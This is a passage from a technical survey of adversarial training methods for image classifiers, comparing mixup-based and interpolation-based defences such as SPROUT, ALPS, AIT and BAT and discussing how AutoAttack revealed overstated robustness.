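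Adding rotations and shifts to adversarial training made the networks agree with people more often, presumably by making such shortcuts less reliable. At large ε, these networks still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

### Training on digits that have changed class

One possible remedy for false labels is to train on the changed digits with the labels people give them. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tried this on MNIST in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. They generated 500 examples with Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm, asked ten people to label them, and used the most common answer for each. For comparison, they also used the algorithm's labels, which they describe as "the label of the starting input". If that means the original digit, these examples kept their original labels.

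They tested each network on ordinary digits, on 100 PGD examples at ε = 0.3, and on 100 handmade examples whose class had changed.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) | Correct on changed digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| PGD | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Ordinary, then changed digits with algorithm's labels | 7.9% | 7.8% | 25.9% |
| PGD, then changed digits with algorithm's labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
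| Ordinary, then changed digits with people's labels | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| PGD, then changed digits with people's labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| PGD examples and changed digits together, people's labels | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Retraining the ordinary network on the changed digits with the algorithm's labels left it with 7.9% clean accuracy, which is worse than guessing, while using people's labels left it with 95.0%. When a network was trained on the changed digits after PGD training, it lost much of its robustness to PGD. Training on the changed digits and PGD examples together preserved more of it.

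Joint training is a compromise between the two kinds of error. Rauter and colleagues calculate that it gives the best combined accuracy if between 43% and 90% of the attacks change the true class, and that ordinary or PGD training is better outside this range. The accuracies fluctuated during training. At one point the jointly trained network reached 87% and 76% on the two kinds of attack, but using the test results to pick that point would overstate the method's accuracy.

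Retraining on 500 examples labelled by people restored some of the accuracy on changed digits that PGD training had removed. But none of the retrained networks did better on these digits than the ordinary network, which had no adversarial training and scored 80%. With only 100 test images of each kind, differences of a few points mean little.

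## Do random moves toward other examples protect against attacks?

In their main experiments on DAT and Untied MixUp, Perrault Archambault and co-authors measured errors only on unmodified test images, so most of the evidence about attacks comes from mixup. Since DAT with the matching policy has the same expected loss as mixup, it should have much the same weaknesses, although its noisier updates may lead to a somewhat different network. We can infer little from mixup results about DAT with other policies, such as drawing λ only between 0.5 and 1, because the average targets differ.

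### Single-step and iterative attacks on ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues attacked ResNet-101 networks on ImageNet, changing each pixel value by at most 4 brightness levels. In a white-box attack, the attacker computes gradients from the network under attack. For their black-box attack, they generated the adversarial examples using a separate, ordinarily trained network. The iterative attack takes ten small FGSM steps. Without an attack, networks of this type misclassify about 21% or 22% of images.

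| Attack | Error, ordinary training | Error, mixup |
|---|---|---|
| White-box FGSM | 90.7% | 75.2% |
| White-box iterative | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Black-box FGSM | 57.0% | 46.0% |
| Black-box iterative | 57.3% | 40.9% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the mixup network as 2.7 times more robust to white-box FGSM than the ordinary network because it still got 24.8% of images right, against 9.3%. Such ratios mislead when both numbers are small. By the same measure, mixup would be four times as robust to the iterative white-box attack, where it got 0.4% of images right instead of 0.1%. Zhang and colleagues don't claim this, and they say that neither network withstands the iterative attack. Under this attack, the mixup network was also slightly more likely to leave the true class out of its top five guesses (95.8% error against 93.4%).

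The gain nearly vanishes because the iterative attack recomputes the gradient at each step. Suppose raising one value increases the loss for the first 2 levels and lowers it after that. FGSM moves the full 4 levels and goes past the peak, while an iterative attack can turn back. Each value's gradient also changes as the other values move, so a direction that increases the loss at the start may lower it 4 levels away.

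For the mixup network, at least 99.6% of the images had an adversarial example within 4 levels, but FGSM failed to find one for about a quarter of all images, compared with about 9% for the ordinary network. Mixup therefore made FGSM worse at finding adversarial examples but removed very few of them, which is a mild case of gradient masking.

The gain against black-box attacks is larger and persists against iterative attacks. But the attack examples came from an ordinarily trained network, which is probably more similar to another ordinary network than to a mixup network. An attacker who knew about the defence could train a mixup network and use it to generate the examples, which Zhang and colleagues didn't test.

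### Longer attacks on CIFAR-10

At the usual ε of about 8/255, mixup gives essentially no protection against PGD. In *Self-Progressing Robust Training*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network, an older type of image classifier, with mixup alone. Its robust accuracy was 0.76% under 20-step PGD and 0.08% under 100-step PGD, compared with 0.6% and 0.1% for the same network with ordinary training. A stronger attack such as AutoAttack would hardly change this conclusion, since it could only lower a figure already close to zero.

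Their mixup used α = 0.2, which corresponds to short DAT moves. A larger study with α = 1, *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness* (Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues, 2024), reached a similar result. It noted that earlier claims of robustness came from experiments that also used classical augmentation, such as crops and flips, and that fixed the share of augmented images in advance. The study varied both the classical augmentation and the share of augmented images.

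They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three times for each setting. Besides mixup, they tested:

- Manifold Mixup, which blends the network's hidden activations
- CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one picture into another
- Cutout, which blanks out a square
- pictures from a generative diffusion model, on CIFAR-10 only

They used each method alone and together with classical augmentation, and raised the share of augmented images from 10% to 100% in 10-point steps. The attack was 100-step PGD, with ℓ∞ limits from 1/255 to 8/255 and ℓ2 limits from 0.01 to 1.

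At 1/255, networks trained with mixup alone were clearly less robust than networks trained without any augmentation, and more mixing made them worse. Manifold Mixup and CutMix had the same effect, Cutout reduced robustness slightly, and the generated pictures increased it slightly. Classical augmentation alone improved robustness a lot. Classical augmentation with mixup also improved it, but by less, which suggests that mixup took away some of the benefit of the crops and flips. The comparison isn't exact, because the combined runs applied the classical changes to only half of the images.

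These differences appear only under very weak attacks. At the standard limit of 8/255, judging by the plots, every network in the study misclassified more than 99.7% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, whatever the augmentation. Even the classical methods that "improve robustness" offer no useful protection at that limit.

Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues also looked for a cause in the augmented pictures by comparing them with two existing sets of altered CIFAR-10 pictures. The robust set keeps only features that an adversarially trained network uses, while the non-robust set keeps features that an ordinary network uses, many of which predict the class but mean nothing to people. For each augmented picture, the researchers found the most similar picture in either set or among the other augmented pictures. For mixup, 53% of these nearest neighbours were in the non-robust set, compared with 13% for classical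 augmentation.

This is weak evidence that mixup teaches non-robust features. Mixup pictures also had more neighbours in the robust set, 20% compared with 9%, so they may simply be farther from one another. Cutout had nearly the same ratio of non-robust to robust neighbours as mixup, yet it did much less harm.

### The bound on adversarial loss

Zhang, Deng and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the mixup loss is an upper bound on the loss under a small attack, which seems to suggest that random moves do protect against attacks. But their proof first converts mixup into moves that keep the original label, so the result is really about DAT.

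Take two classes, with labels y = 0 and y = 1. The model computes a score f(x) and gives class 1 the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)). Let g be the gradient of the score with respect to the input, and let t = 1 − λ be the fraction of the way that x moves toward its partner x'. If the label stays the same, the loss at the moved input is approximately

loss at x + t(p − y)·g·(x' − x) + ½t²·p(1 − p)·(g·(x' − x))²

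This is a second-order expansion, meaning that it ignores terms in t³ and above. The full formula has one more term, for the curvature of f. That term is zero for a linear model, and almost everywhere for a ReLU network, which is made of linear pieces. The bound then follows in four steps:

1. Shift the data so that the average input is zero. Averaged over all partners, g·x' is then zero, and the middle term becomes −t(p − y)·g·x.
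2. For a linear model or a ReLU network without constant offsets, g·x equals f(x). If the model classifies x correctly, the middle term is positive and equals t·|p − y|·|f(x)|.
3. An attacker who may change the input by an ℓ2 distance η can raise the loss by about η·|p − y|·‖g‖, by moving along the gradient.
4. With an average move of t̄, the two increases are equal when η = t̄·|f(x)|/‖g‖. At this distance, the squared term for DAT is also at least as large as the attacker's.

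The DAT loss, and therefore the mixup loss, is then at least as high as the loss under an attack of size η, so lowering either one lowers an upper bound on the attacked loss.

#### How large an attack does the bound cover?

For a linear classifier, |f(x)|/‖g‖ is the distance from x to the class boundary. The bound therefore covers attacks that go a fraction t̄ of the way to the boundary (a third for mixup with α = 1, a seventh for α = 0.2), which are too small to change the predicted class. The theorem limits how much such an attack can raise the loss, but it doesn't set a minimum distance between the examples and the boundary, so an example may still be close enough for an attacker to push it across. For a ReLU network, the same ratio is what the distance to the boundary would be if the local linear piece continued that far, but the real boundary may be closer.

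Zhang, Deng and colleagues express the limit through the cosine of the angle between the input and the gradient. In ℓ∞ terms, the bound covers

ε = t̄ × c × |cos(g, x)|

where c is the typical size of the values in the shifted image. Suppose c is 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, and t̄ is a third. To cover the usual 8/255, the cosine would have to be 0.38. If the gradient had no relation to the image, the cosine would typically be about 0.018 in 3,072 dimensions, and ε would be less than half a brightness level.

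In a small network trained on 100 random points with ten dimensions each, the lowest cosine for any point rose from 0.00002 to 0.061 during training, and several points ended above 0.8. A cosine of 0.061 would correspond to about 1.3/255 in the image example. But with only ten dimensions, even unrelated directions have a cosine of about 0.3, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with photographs.

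#### Assumptions behind the bound

The theorem covers two-class problems with logistic loss and assumes the model already classifies the training examples correctly. It also replaces both losses with second-order approximations around the original input. Zhang, Deng and colleagues checked the approximation of the mixup loss on two-moons, a simple two-dimensional dataset, and found it accurate. An input moved a third of the way from one photograph to another probably crosses many of the network's linear regions, so the slope at the original photograph may predict the loss at the new input poorly.

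The approximation also helps explain why the theory agrees with FGSM results but not with PGD results. For a ReLU network, the approximate attacked loss depends only on the score and its gradient at the original input, much as FGSM does. PGD exploits changes in the gradient near that input, which the formula leaves out. Zhang, Deng and colleagues tested robustness using FGSM on SVHN, where mixup did much better than ordinary training. They claim protection only against small attacks and leave stronger ones to future work.

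Sohn and colleagues extend the theory to GenLabel, which relabels blends using estimated class densities. For logistic regression and fully connected ReLU networks, the GenLabel loss is a tighter upper bound on the loss under attack than the mixup loss. A tighter bound doesn't by itself make a network more robust, but they also measured better robustness on low-dimensional datasets. The densities are still hard to estimate for images.

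### Directions that partners rarely cover

An example with two input values shows how DAT can leave a model completely exposed. Suppose every cat is at (1, 0) and every dog is at (−1, 0), and the model answers "cat" when this score is positive:

2x₁ + 100x₂

Every blend of these examples has x₂ = 0, so the weight of 100 never affects the DAT or mixup loss, and minimizing either loss does not reduce it. An attacker can make the model classify a cat as a dog by lowering x₂ by slightly more than 0.02. PGD training would find this change at once and reduce the weight.

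CIFAR-10 has far more examples, and their differences cover the space better, but very unevenly. In 3,072 dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular. The cosine between them is typically about 1/√3,072, or 0.018, an angle of 89 degrees. This explains the earlier estimate, in which a DAT move changed the loss far less than an FGSM step. If two pictures differ by 0.25 in every value, moving one a third of the way toward the other has an ℓ2 length of 4.6, more than twice the 1.74 of an FGSM change of 8/255. But if the two directions are unrelated, the DAT move goes only about 5% as far in the attack's direction as the attack itself. Having many partners doesn't help much, because the closest of 49,999 random directions would still typically be about 86 degrees from the attack.

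Some inter-class moves should line up with an attack better than random directions would, because they follow differences between real pictures. But pictures differ mostly in broad patterns of light and colour, and much less in fine patterns such as a faint checkerboard. The squared term in the expansion penalises the square of the model's slope in each direction, in proportion to how much the data vary in that direction. If a broad pattern accounts for 10% of the variation between pictures and a checkerboard for 0.001%, the model's slope along the checkerboard can be 100 times as steep for the same penalty. An attacker can then exploit that slope by adding a checkerboard to a picture, even though natural pictures barely differ in that way.

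In the original mixup paper, Zhang and colleagues similarly say that mixup penalises the gradient along "the most plausible directions", such as those to other training points. They count this as an advantage because it needs no extra computation, but it is also mixup's main weakness against an attacker who can choose implausible directions.

Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues found that small changes in random directions rarely alter a network's prediction. For each test image, they drew random points at a fixed distance and counted how often the prediction changed, which they call decision-function roughness. In their plots for CIFAR-10, random changes of ℓ2 length 0.1 altered about 1% of predictions or fewer. PGD changes of the same length left the networks wrong on roughly 50% to 90% of images, including those they already got wrong without an attack. Random noise isn't the same as a move toward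 a partner, but both choose a direction without using the model.

Networks with rougher decision functions were also more vulnerable to PGD, and mixup alone made the function rougher. Zhang and colleagues found that mixup reduces gradients, but they measured gradients on the lines between training examples. The two findings can both be true, because a network can be smooth along those lines and rough in other directions around a test image.

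### SPROUT

If random moves toward partners miss the dangerous directions, adding other kinds of randomness might cover more of them. Cheng and colleagues propose such a method, called SPROUT, which never generates an attack during training. Each update works as follows:

1. Add random Gaussian noise to every picture, with a standard deviation of 0.1.
2. Blend pairs of noisy pictures and their labels with mixup.
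3. Replace each mixed label with a random soft label. The distribution of these labels depends partly on the mixed label and partly on a list of adjustable numbers, β, with one number per class.
4. Update the network to lower the loss, and update β to raise it.

The last step has the same minimise-and-maximise structure as norm-ball training, but the adversary changes the labels instead of the pictures. This is much cheaper. Ten epochs on a wide ResNet took 2,728 seconds, compared with 14,246 for PGD training and 1,450 for ordinary training. (The formula in the text gives the mixed label a weight of 0.99 and β a weight of 0.01, but the pseudocode swaps the two weights, so anyone who wants to reproduce the method should check the published code.)

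Cheng and colleagues report higher robust accuracy with SPROUT than with PGD training. At an ε of about 8/255, the wide ResNet trained with SPROUT reached 64.58% accuracy under 100-step PGD, compared with 45.32% when trained with PGD. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 90.56% compared with 87.25%. The table shows what each component of SPROUT contributed in VGG-16.

| Training of VGG-16 | Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD | Robust accuracy, 100-step PGD |
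|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 0.76% | 0.08% |
| Gaussian noise | 12.44% | 9.46% |
| Adjustable labels | 29.64% | 9.77% |
| Mixup and adjustable labels | 17.53% | 7.97% |
| Gaussian noise and mixup | 41.88% | 40.29% |
| Gaussian noise and adjustable labels | 55.27% | 53.79% |
| SPROUT (all three) | 62.64% | 58.93% |
| PGD training | 36.63% | 36.29% |

Adding Mixup to the other two components raises accuracy by about 5 points under the longer attack, but adding it to adjustable labels alone slightly lowers accuracy. Cheng and colleagues describe SPROUT's accuracy as close to the sum of its parts, but under 100-step PGD, the accuracies of the three parts add up to 19%, while SPROUT reaches 59%.

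Three results suggest that gradient masking accounts for some of this. With adjustable labels alone, two thirds of the measured robustness disappears when PGD takes 100 steps instead of 20, so the shorter attack must have missed many adversarial examples. For the full method, accuracy falls by about 4 points between 20 and 200 steps, compared with less than 1 point for PGD training. Noise alone gives 9% and mixup alone almost nothing, so it is also surprising that together they beat a network trained on the attack itself.

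Cheng and colleagues tested for gradient masking by transferring adversarial examples from ordinarily trained networks. SPROUT's VGG-16 classified 86.28% of them correctly, and the PGD-trained VGG-16 classified 79.13% correctly. Both figures are within 3 points of the networks' clean accuracy, so the transferred examples were too weak to reveal much. Cheng and colleagues also plotted the loss around an image and found it smoother for SPROUT than for the other methods, but the plot covers only two of 3,072 directions.

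The main results come from tests with PGD, the C&W attack (another method that follows gradients) and these transferred examples. A gradient-free attack such as Square, which is part of AutoAttack, would be a better test of whether SPROUT's robustness is real. Until SPROUT passes such a test, its 64.58% is best read as an upper bound, and the true figure may be far lower.

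## What changes when the move is optimised against the model?

DAT and mixup choose the partner and the distance at random, so they seldom move an input in a direction where the network is weak. Other methods also move inputs toward another example or class, but they use the current network to choose part of the training example. Adversarial Labelling of Perturbed Samples (ALPS) uses the network to choose the label, Adversarial Interpolation Training (AIT) uses it to choose how the image changes, and Bilateral Adversarial Training (BAT) uses it for both. AIT and BAT also restore the norm-ball constraint, so no pixel value changes by more than a few brightness levels.

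### ALPS: a random move with the worst label

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Regularization with Adversarial Labelling of Perturbed Samples*, proposed ALPS to improve clean accuracy and robustness together. Two of them, Yongyi Mao and Richong Zhang, also worked on DAT. In ALPS the picture moves as in DAT, partway toward a random partner whose label plays no role. The training problem is:

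minimise over θ the average over (x, y), x' and λ of [ the maximum over ỹ with ‖ỹ − y‖₁ ≤ r of L(θ, λx + (1 − λ)x', ỹ) ]

The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes to the label's entries. Since the entries must still sum to 1, a radius of r allows at most r/2 of the label's weight to move from the true class to other classes.

Unlike the inner maximum in norm-ball training, this one has an exact solution. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so moving a share s of the label from "cat" to class k raises the loss by

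s·(log p_cat − log p_k)

The increase is largest for the class with the lowest predicted probability, so the worst label puts r/2 on that class and keeps 1 − r/2 on the true class.

Suppose a blend is mostly cat with some dog, and the network gives 60% to cat, 30% to dog and only 0.1% to truck, the lowest of any class. With r = 0.2, the label becomes 90% cat and 10% truck, although the picture contains no truck. The loss rises from 0.51 to 1.15. Finding this label takes very little extra computation, because training computes the predictions anyway.

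If the network raises its probability for "truck", another class becomes the least likely and receives the 10% instead. For a single picture labelled "cat", the prediction with the lowest worst-case loss is 90% cat and 1.1% for each of the other nine classes. Label smoothing with a share of 10% has the same optimum. ALPS therefore resembles DAT with label smoothing, though training on many overlapping blends may make the two differ in practice.

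Guo and colleagues draw λ from a Beta distribution whose most likely value lies between 0.75 and 1, so most moves are short. Beta(10, 2), for example, peaks at 0.9. With that distribution and the kept labels alone, the formula for Untied MixUp would give a blend of 60% cat and 40% dog an average target of 96% cat. Most of the label softness in ALPS can therefore come from the worst-label step, whereas in mixup it comes from the position of the blend.

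#### Results for ALPS

Guo and colleagues trained two kinds of network on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. ALPS had the lowest clean error in all eight comparisons. The researchers then attacked the PreAct ResNet-18 networks, changing each pixel value by at most 4 levels. The table gives test errors for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and PGD used ten steps.

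| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.13% | 39.02% | 58.33% | 25.97% | 83.03% |
| Label smoothing | 5.66% | 27.38% | 42.78% | 24.85% | 79.65% |
| Mixup | 4.22% | 31.96% | 71.02% | 22.07% | 88.80% |
| ALPS | 4.15% | 24.00% | 44.55% | 21.75% | 68.34% |

ALPS is only slightly more accurate than mixup on clean inputs. On CIFAR-10 the gain is 0.07 points, less than the reported variation of about 0.12 points for each method. Guo and colleagues also tuned the distribution of λ and the label radius for ALPS, but used α = 1 throughout for mixup.

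Under PGD, ALPS does much better than mixup, but plain label smoothing does slightly better than ALPS on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, ALPS beats label smoothing by 11 points, so it adds robustness beyond what smoothing provides, at least against this attack.

However, the attack may have been weak. The ordinary network still classified about 42% of the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, which is surprisingly high for an undefended network. Guo and colleagues checked for gradient masking by running PGD for 200 steps with no limit on the size of the change. Accuracy fell to zero in seven of eight cases and to 0.22% in the other. This rules out gradients that are useless everywhere, but it doesn't show that PGD finds most of the adversarial examples within 4 levels, because an unlimited attack can make larger changes, where adversarial examples are much easier to find.

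### AIT: moving toward a partner's features

Zhang and Xu's *Adversarial Interpolation Training* (2020) goes back to partner examples but measures closeness inside the network. A network's features are the numbers in one of its later layers, from which it computes the class scores. *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* had already shown that small changes to one image can bring its features close to those of a chosen guide image. AIT creates changes of this kind during training:

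1. Pair each picture x with another picture x' from the same batch, whatever its class.
2. Start from a random point within ε of x.
3. Compute the gradient of the distance between the features of this point and those of x'.
4. Move every value in the direction that reduces this distance, then cut back any value that has strayed more than ε from x.
5. Soften the label, taking weight away from the partner's class, and train on the result.

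When a cat is paired with a dog, the moved picture still looks like the same cat because no pixel value changes by more than 8 levels in the usual CIFAR-10 setting, but its features have moved toward the dog's. Unlike a DAT move held to the same limit, an AIT move can use the full 8 levels on every value, because the gradient determines the sign of each change, not the dog's pixels.

The norm ball also removes most of the doubt about the true label. AIT nevertheless changes the label, in the opposite direction to mixup. With K classes and a softening share s, the new label is

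(1 − s)·y + s·(1 − y')/(K − 1)

where 1 − y' is 0 for the partner's class and 1 for every other class. For the cat and dog with ten classes and s = 0.5, the target is 55.6% cat, 0% dog and 5.6% for each of the other eight. Mixup would add weight to "dog", but AIT removes it, so the network learns to rule out "dog" when a cat picture acquires dog-like features.

When partners come from ten balanced classes, the average label is 55% cat and 5% for each other class. This is again label smoothing, with half of the target spread evenly over all ten classes. The individual labels carry extra information, though, because each depends on the partner that the picture moved toward.

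Zhang and Xu reported 68.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, more than 20 points above the figure reported by Mądry and colleagues. ICLR rejected their paper in 2020. The code release, *PyTorch Code for "Adversarial Interpolation Training"*, includes a trained CIFAR-10 network that others could attack.

### BAT: moving toward the most confusing class

*Bilateral Adversarial Training* (BAT; Wang and Zhang, 2018) moves an input toward another class without using any example of that class. Its target is the "most confusing class", the wrong class with the highest predicted probability, which can change as the network learns. If the network assigns a cat picture a probability of 78% for cat and 20% for dog, BAT starts from a random point in the norm ball around the picture and takes one gradient step that makes "dog" more likely.

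The full problem maximises the loss over the picture and the label at once, within separate limits. BAT solves the two parts separately and only approximately. For the label, it takes a share away from the true class and divides it among the other classes in proportion to

−log p_k + log p_MC + 0.01

where p_MC is the probability of the most confusing class. That class gets almost nothing, and the least likely class gets the most. The true class must keep at least nine times as much as any other class, which determines the total share.

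If a model with four classes predicts 77.8% cat, 20% dog, 2% horse and 0.2% truck, the rule gives a target of about 85.7% cat, 0.02% dog, 4.8% horse and 9.5% truck. The picture moves toward "dog" while the label moves away from it, as in AIT. If the wrong classes were all equally likely, the rule would reduce to label smoothing.

#### Why the target class matters

One-step attacks can make adversarial training fail through label leaking. The attack's change to the input depends on the true label, so a network can learn to infer the label from that change. In one of Wang and Zhang's runs with FGSM and no random start, the network scored 99.1% on FGSM images but only 55.2% on unmodified ones. A seven-step attack reduced its accuracy to 0.0%.

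The network trained by aiming at the least likely class also fell to 0.0%. Aiming at the most confusing class left 37.6%, and a random start raised that to 46.8%. Wang and Zhang suggest that the least likely class is a poor target because a small change can rarely turn a picture into something so different.

The choice of target made one-step training workable, but most of BAT's reported advantage came from the labels. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 after comparable training runs.

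| Training | Clean accuracy | 7-step PGD | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most confusing class, original labels | 89.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% |
| Most confusing class, label smoothing | 91.1% | 59.2% | 53.3% |
| Most confusing class, BAT labels | 90.7% | 59.9% | 55.3% |
| Mądry and colleagues' method, original labels | 88.0% | 51.2% | 47.6% |
| Mądry and colleagues' method, BAT labels | 86.8% | 57.8% | 53.2% |

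With the original labels, BAT was less robust than multi-step training. Plain label smoothing raised accuracy under 20-step PGD by about 10 points, and the more elaborate label rule added only 2 more. Clean accuracy hardly changed.

#### Small gradients as a goal

Wang and Zhang designed BAT to give networks a low loss and small gradients. They had found that the average squared length of the gradient was 3.8 for an adversarially trained network and 395 for an undefended one. They reasoned that if the gradient is tiny, attacks that follow it will probably fail, however many steps they take. But gradient masking also makes such attacks fail, so we can't tell from a PGD score whether a network is robust or is only masking its gradients.

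It already looked odd that Wang and Zhang's networks trained with a limit of 4 levels scored better under attacks of 8 levels than those trained with a limit of 8. After the shorter training schedule, they scored 63.1% and 54.6% respectively under 20-step PGD. Wang and Zhang took this as a useful finding about the training limit, and reported 66.9% for the 4-level networks after longer training.

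They checked for gradient masking. Adversarial examples from a separately trained BAT network were less effective than direct attacks, which they took as evidence against masking. They also ran PGD for 1,000 steps, and accuracy stayed at 61.4% with cross-entropy loss and 59.3% with a loss based on the margin between the top scores.

### What AutoAttack found

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack and tested it on networks from dozens of defence papers. The AIT and BAT networks were the published ones, so mistakes in retraining cannot explain the results. The table covers CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Both BAT networks were trained with a limit of 4 levels, and the second was trained with attacks that targeted the most confusing class.

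| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy originally reported | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIT | 90.25% | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| BAT, first network | 92.80% | 58.6% | 29.35% |
| BAT, second network | 92.82% | 66.9% | 26.93% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |

By the reported figures, AIT and BAT beat the network of Mądry and colleagues by 12 to 22 points, but under AutoAttack they trail it by 8 to 17. Of the 49 networks in this evaluation, 13 scored more than 10 points below their reported figures, but few dropped as much as AIT and BAT.

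AIT and BAT still provide real protection. At this limit, AIT keeps about 36% accuracy while mixup alone keeps almost none, so optimising the move against the model helps a great deal. But the results no longer suggest that these methods avoid the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. AIT's clean accuracy is 3 points higher than that of the network of Mądry and colleagues, but its robust accuracy is nearly 8 points lower.

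ALPS is newer than this evaluation, so AutoAttack's results for AIT and BAT say nothing direct about its accuracy.

### Why PGD overstated the robustness

The individual attacks in AutoAttack show where the original tests went wrong. The columns below give the accuracy remaining after each attack. The first version of PGD maximises cross-entropy, while the second targets nine wrong classes in turn and uses a different loss.

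| Network | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, one target class at a time | FAB | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIT | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% |
| BAT, first network | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% |
| BAT, second network | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% |

AutoAttack's improved cross-entropy attack adjusts its own step sizes, but on AIT it still did slightly worse than the original paper's tests. It missed most of the adversarial examples, as did Square, which uses no gradients. The two attacks that succeeded both follow gradients, so these networks do have informative gradients, but the gradient of the cross-entropy loss led the attack to the wrong inputs.

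The alternative is the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss. Logits are the raw class scores before the network turns them into probabilities. For a true class y, the loss is

−(z_y − highest score of any other class) / (highest score − third-highest score)

It becomes positive exactly when the network's answer is wrong, and multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change it.

When Croce and Hein ran the DLR attack without fixing a target class, AIT kept 49.40% accuracy. Switching the loss therefore accounts for about 22 points of the drop from 71.40%, and aiming at one class at a time accounts for another 12. Some of the drop may come from the number of attempts, since the cross-entropy attack ran once, the untargeted DLR attack five times and the targeted one nine times. For the network of Mądry and colleagues, the same changes made a difference of less than 2 points.

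This also explains why 1,000 steps of PGD revealed so little about BAT. Croce and Hein warn that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength, because the loss often stops improving after a few steps.

#### What soft labels may do to the gradient

Croce and Hein give one reason why cross-entropy attacks can fail. When a network is almost 100% certain of the true class, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. They demonstrated this on a different defence, where dividing the logits by a constant made PGD effective again. This explanation fits AIT and BAT less well, since soft labels train a network not to be that certain.

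The formula for the gradient suggests another possibility. Suppose the network gives 55% to cat and 5% to each of the nine other classes. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then

−0.45·∇z_cat + 0.05·(∇z_dog + ∇z_truck + … )

where ∇z is the gradient of a class's score. A step in this direction lowers the score for "cat" and tries to raise all nine others equally. Only one of them has to overtake "cat", but the changes that favour "dog" may partly cancel those that favour "truck". A targeted attack puts all its effort into one class. This would fit the large effect of aiming at classes one at a time, but it is a conjecture from the formula, and these evaluations did not isolate it.

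*Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) gives a related explanation. An attack usually must lower the true class's score and raise another's, but the gradient for one of these goals can dominate and pull the attack in a poor direction. An attack designed to address this problem reduced the PGD robustness of AIT, BAT and a related defence, Feature Scattering, by 20 to 27%. All three soften their labels, so the researchers suspected that label smoothing contributes to the imbalance.

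They tested this by training the same type of network with and without a smoothing share of 0.5. Smoothing increased the imbalance immediately, especially in ordinary training, and adversarial training partly limited the increase. This is direct evidence that smoothing can mislead gradient attacks. It doesn't show how much of the 32-point gap for AIT comes from its labels, because the moved pictures may contribute too. Measuring that would require training AIT networks with and without soft labels and testing both with AutoAttack.

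*Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) agrees that smoothing brings no real or stable robustness, but it calls the explanation from imbalanced gradients too absolute and leaves the cause open. *LAFEAT*, which attacks networks through their internal features and includes AIT among its targets, suggests that the loss can be flat around an image while those features change sharply.

Wang and Zhang's comparison of labels is consistent with the suspicion but does not settle it. Softening the labels raised PGD accuracy by about 10 points with the picture attack unchanged, but they measured that gain with the kind of attack that soft labels may mislead. The same doubt applies to ALPS and SPROUT, which also soften their labels. Testing them with Square alone would not resolve the doubt, because AIT kept 66.88% accuracy under Square, so both methods also need testing with the targeted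 attacks.

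## What do norm-bounded attacks and class mixing achieve together?

AIT and BAT build the other class into the attack. Other methods keep an ordinary norm-bounded attack such as PGD and add mixup separately. The attack can be applied before, after, or through the mixing. This choice affects the attack's strength and whether training with the original labels would still have the same expected loss as training with mixed labels.

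### Attacking first, then mixing

Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Interpolated Adversarial Training*, attack first. Despite the similar name, their method (IAT) has little in common with AIT, which moves a picture toward its partner's features. An update of IAT has four steps:

1. Blend pairs of unmodified pictures and their labels with mixup, and compute the loss L_clean.
2. Run PGD on each picture separately, using its original label.
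3. Blend pairs of attacked pictures, mix their original labels in the same proportion, and compute the loss L_adv.
4. Update the network to lower the combined loss (L_clean + L_adv)/2.

IAT mixes the labels, but it could get the same expected loss without mixing them. It would move each attacked cat picture toward an attacked dog picture, keep the label "cat" and draw λ from the policy with density 2λ. The proof that links mixup to DAT still works with attacked pictures in place of the originals, because the attack on each picture depends on neither its partner nor λ.

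IAT nearly halved the clean error of a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, from 12.32% with plain PGD training to 6.45%. The error under 20-step PGD hardly changed, from 54.87% to 54.89%. Both methods trained on equal parts unmodified and attacked images, so the difference comes from the blending. With a ResNet-18, the clean error fell from 14.12% to 10.12%, while the error under attack rose slightly, from 61.00% to 61.62%.

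IAT's advantage over plain PGD training on clean pictures remains under weak attacks but not under strong ones. When an attack could change each pixel value by 1 level, the ResNet-18 trained with IAT had an error of 17.90%, compared with 21.44% for plain PGD training. At 10 levels, the errors were 78.49% for IAT and 74.66% for plain PGD training.

Lamb and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes a network's features retain too much irrelevant detail, and that blending counteracts this. To test this, they froze each network's features and trained a small network on them to fit 10,000 random labels. The small network fitted 97.00% of the labels using features from PGD training, but 71.00% using features from IAT with Manifold Mixup, the version that blends hidden activations. With features from Manifold Mixup without any attack, it fitted 64.17%, so blending accounts for most of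 this effect.

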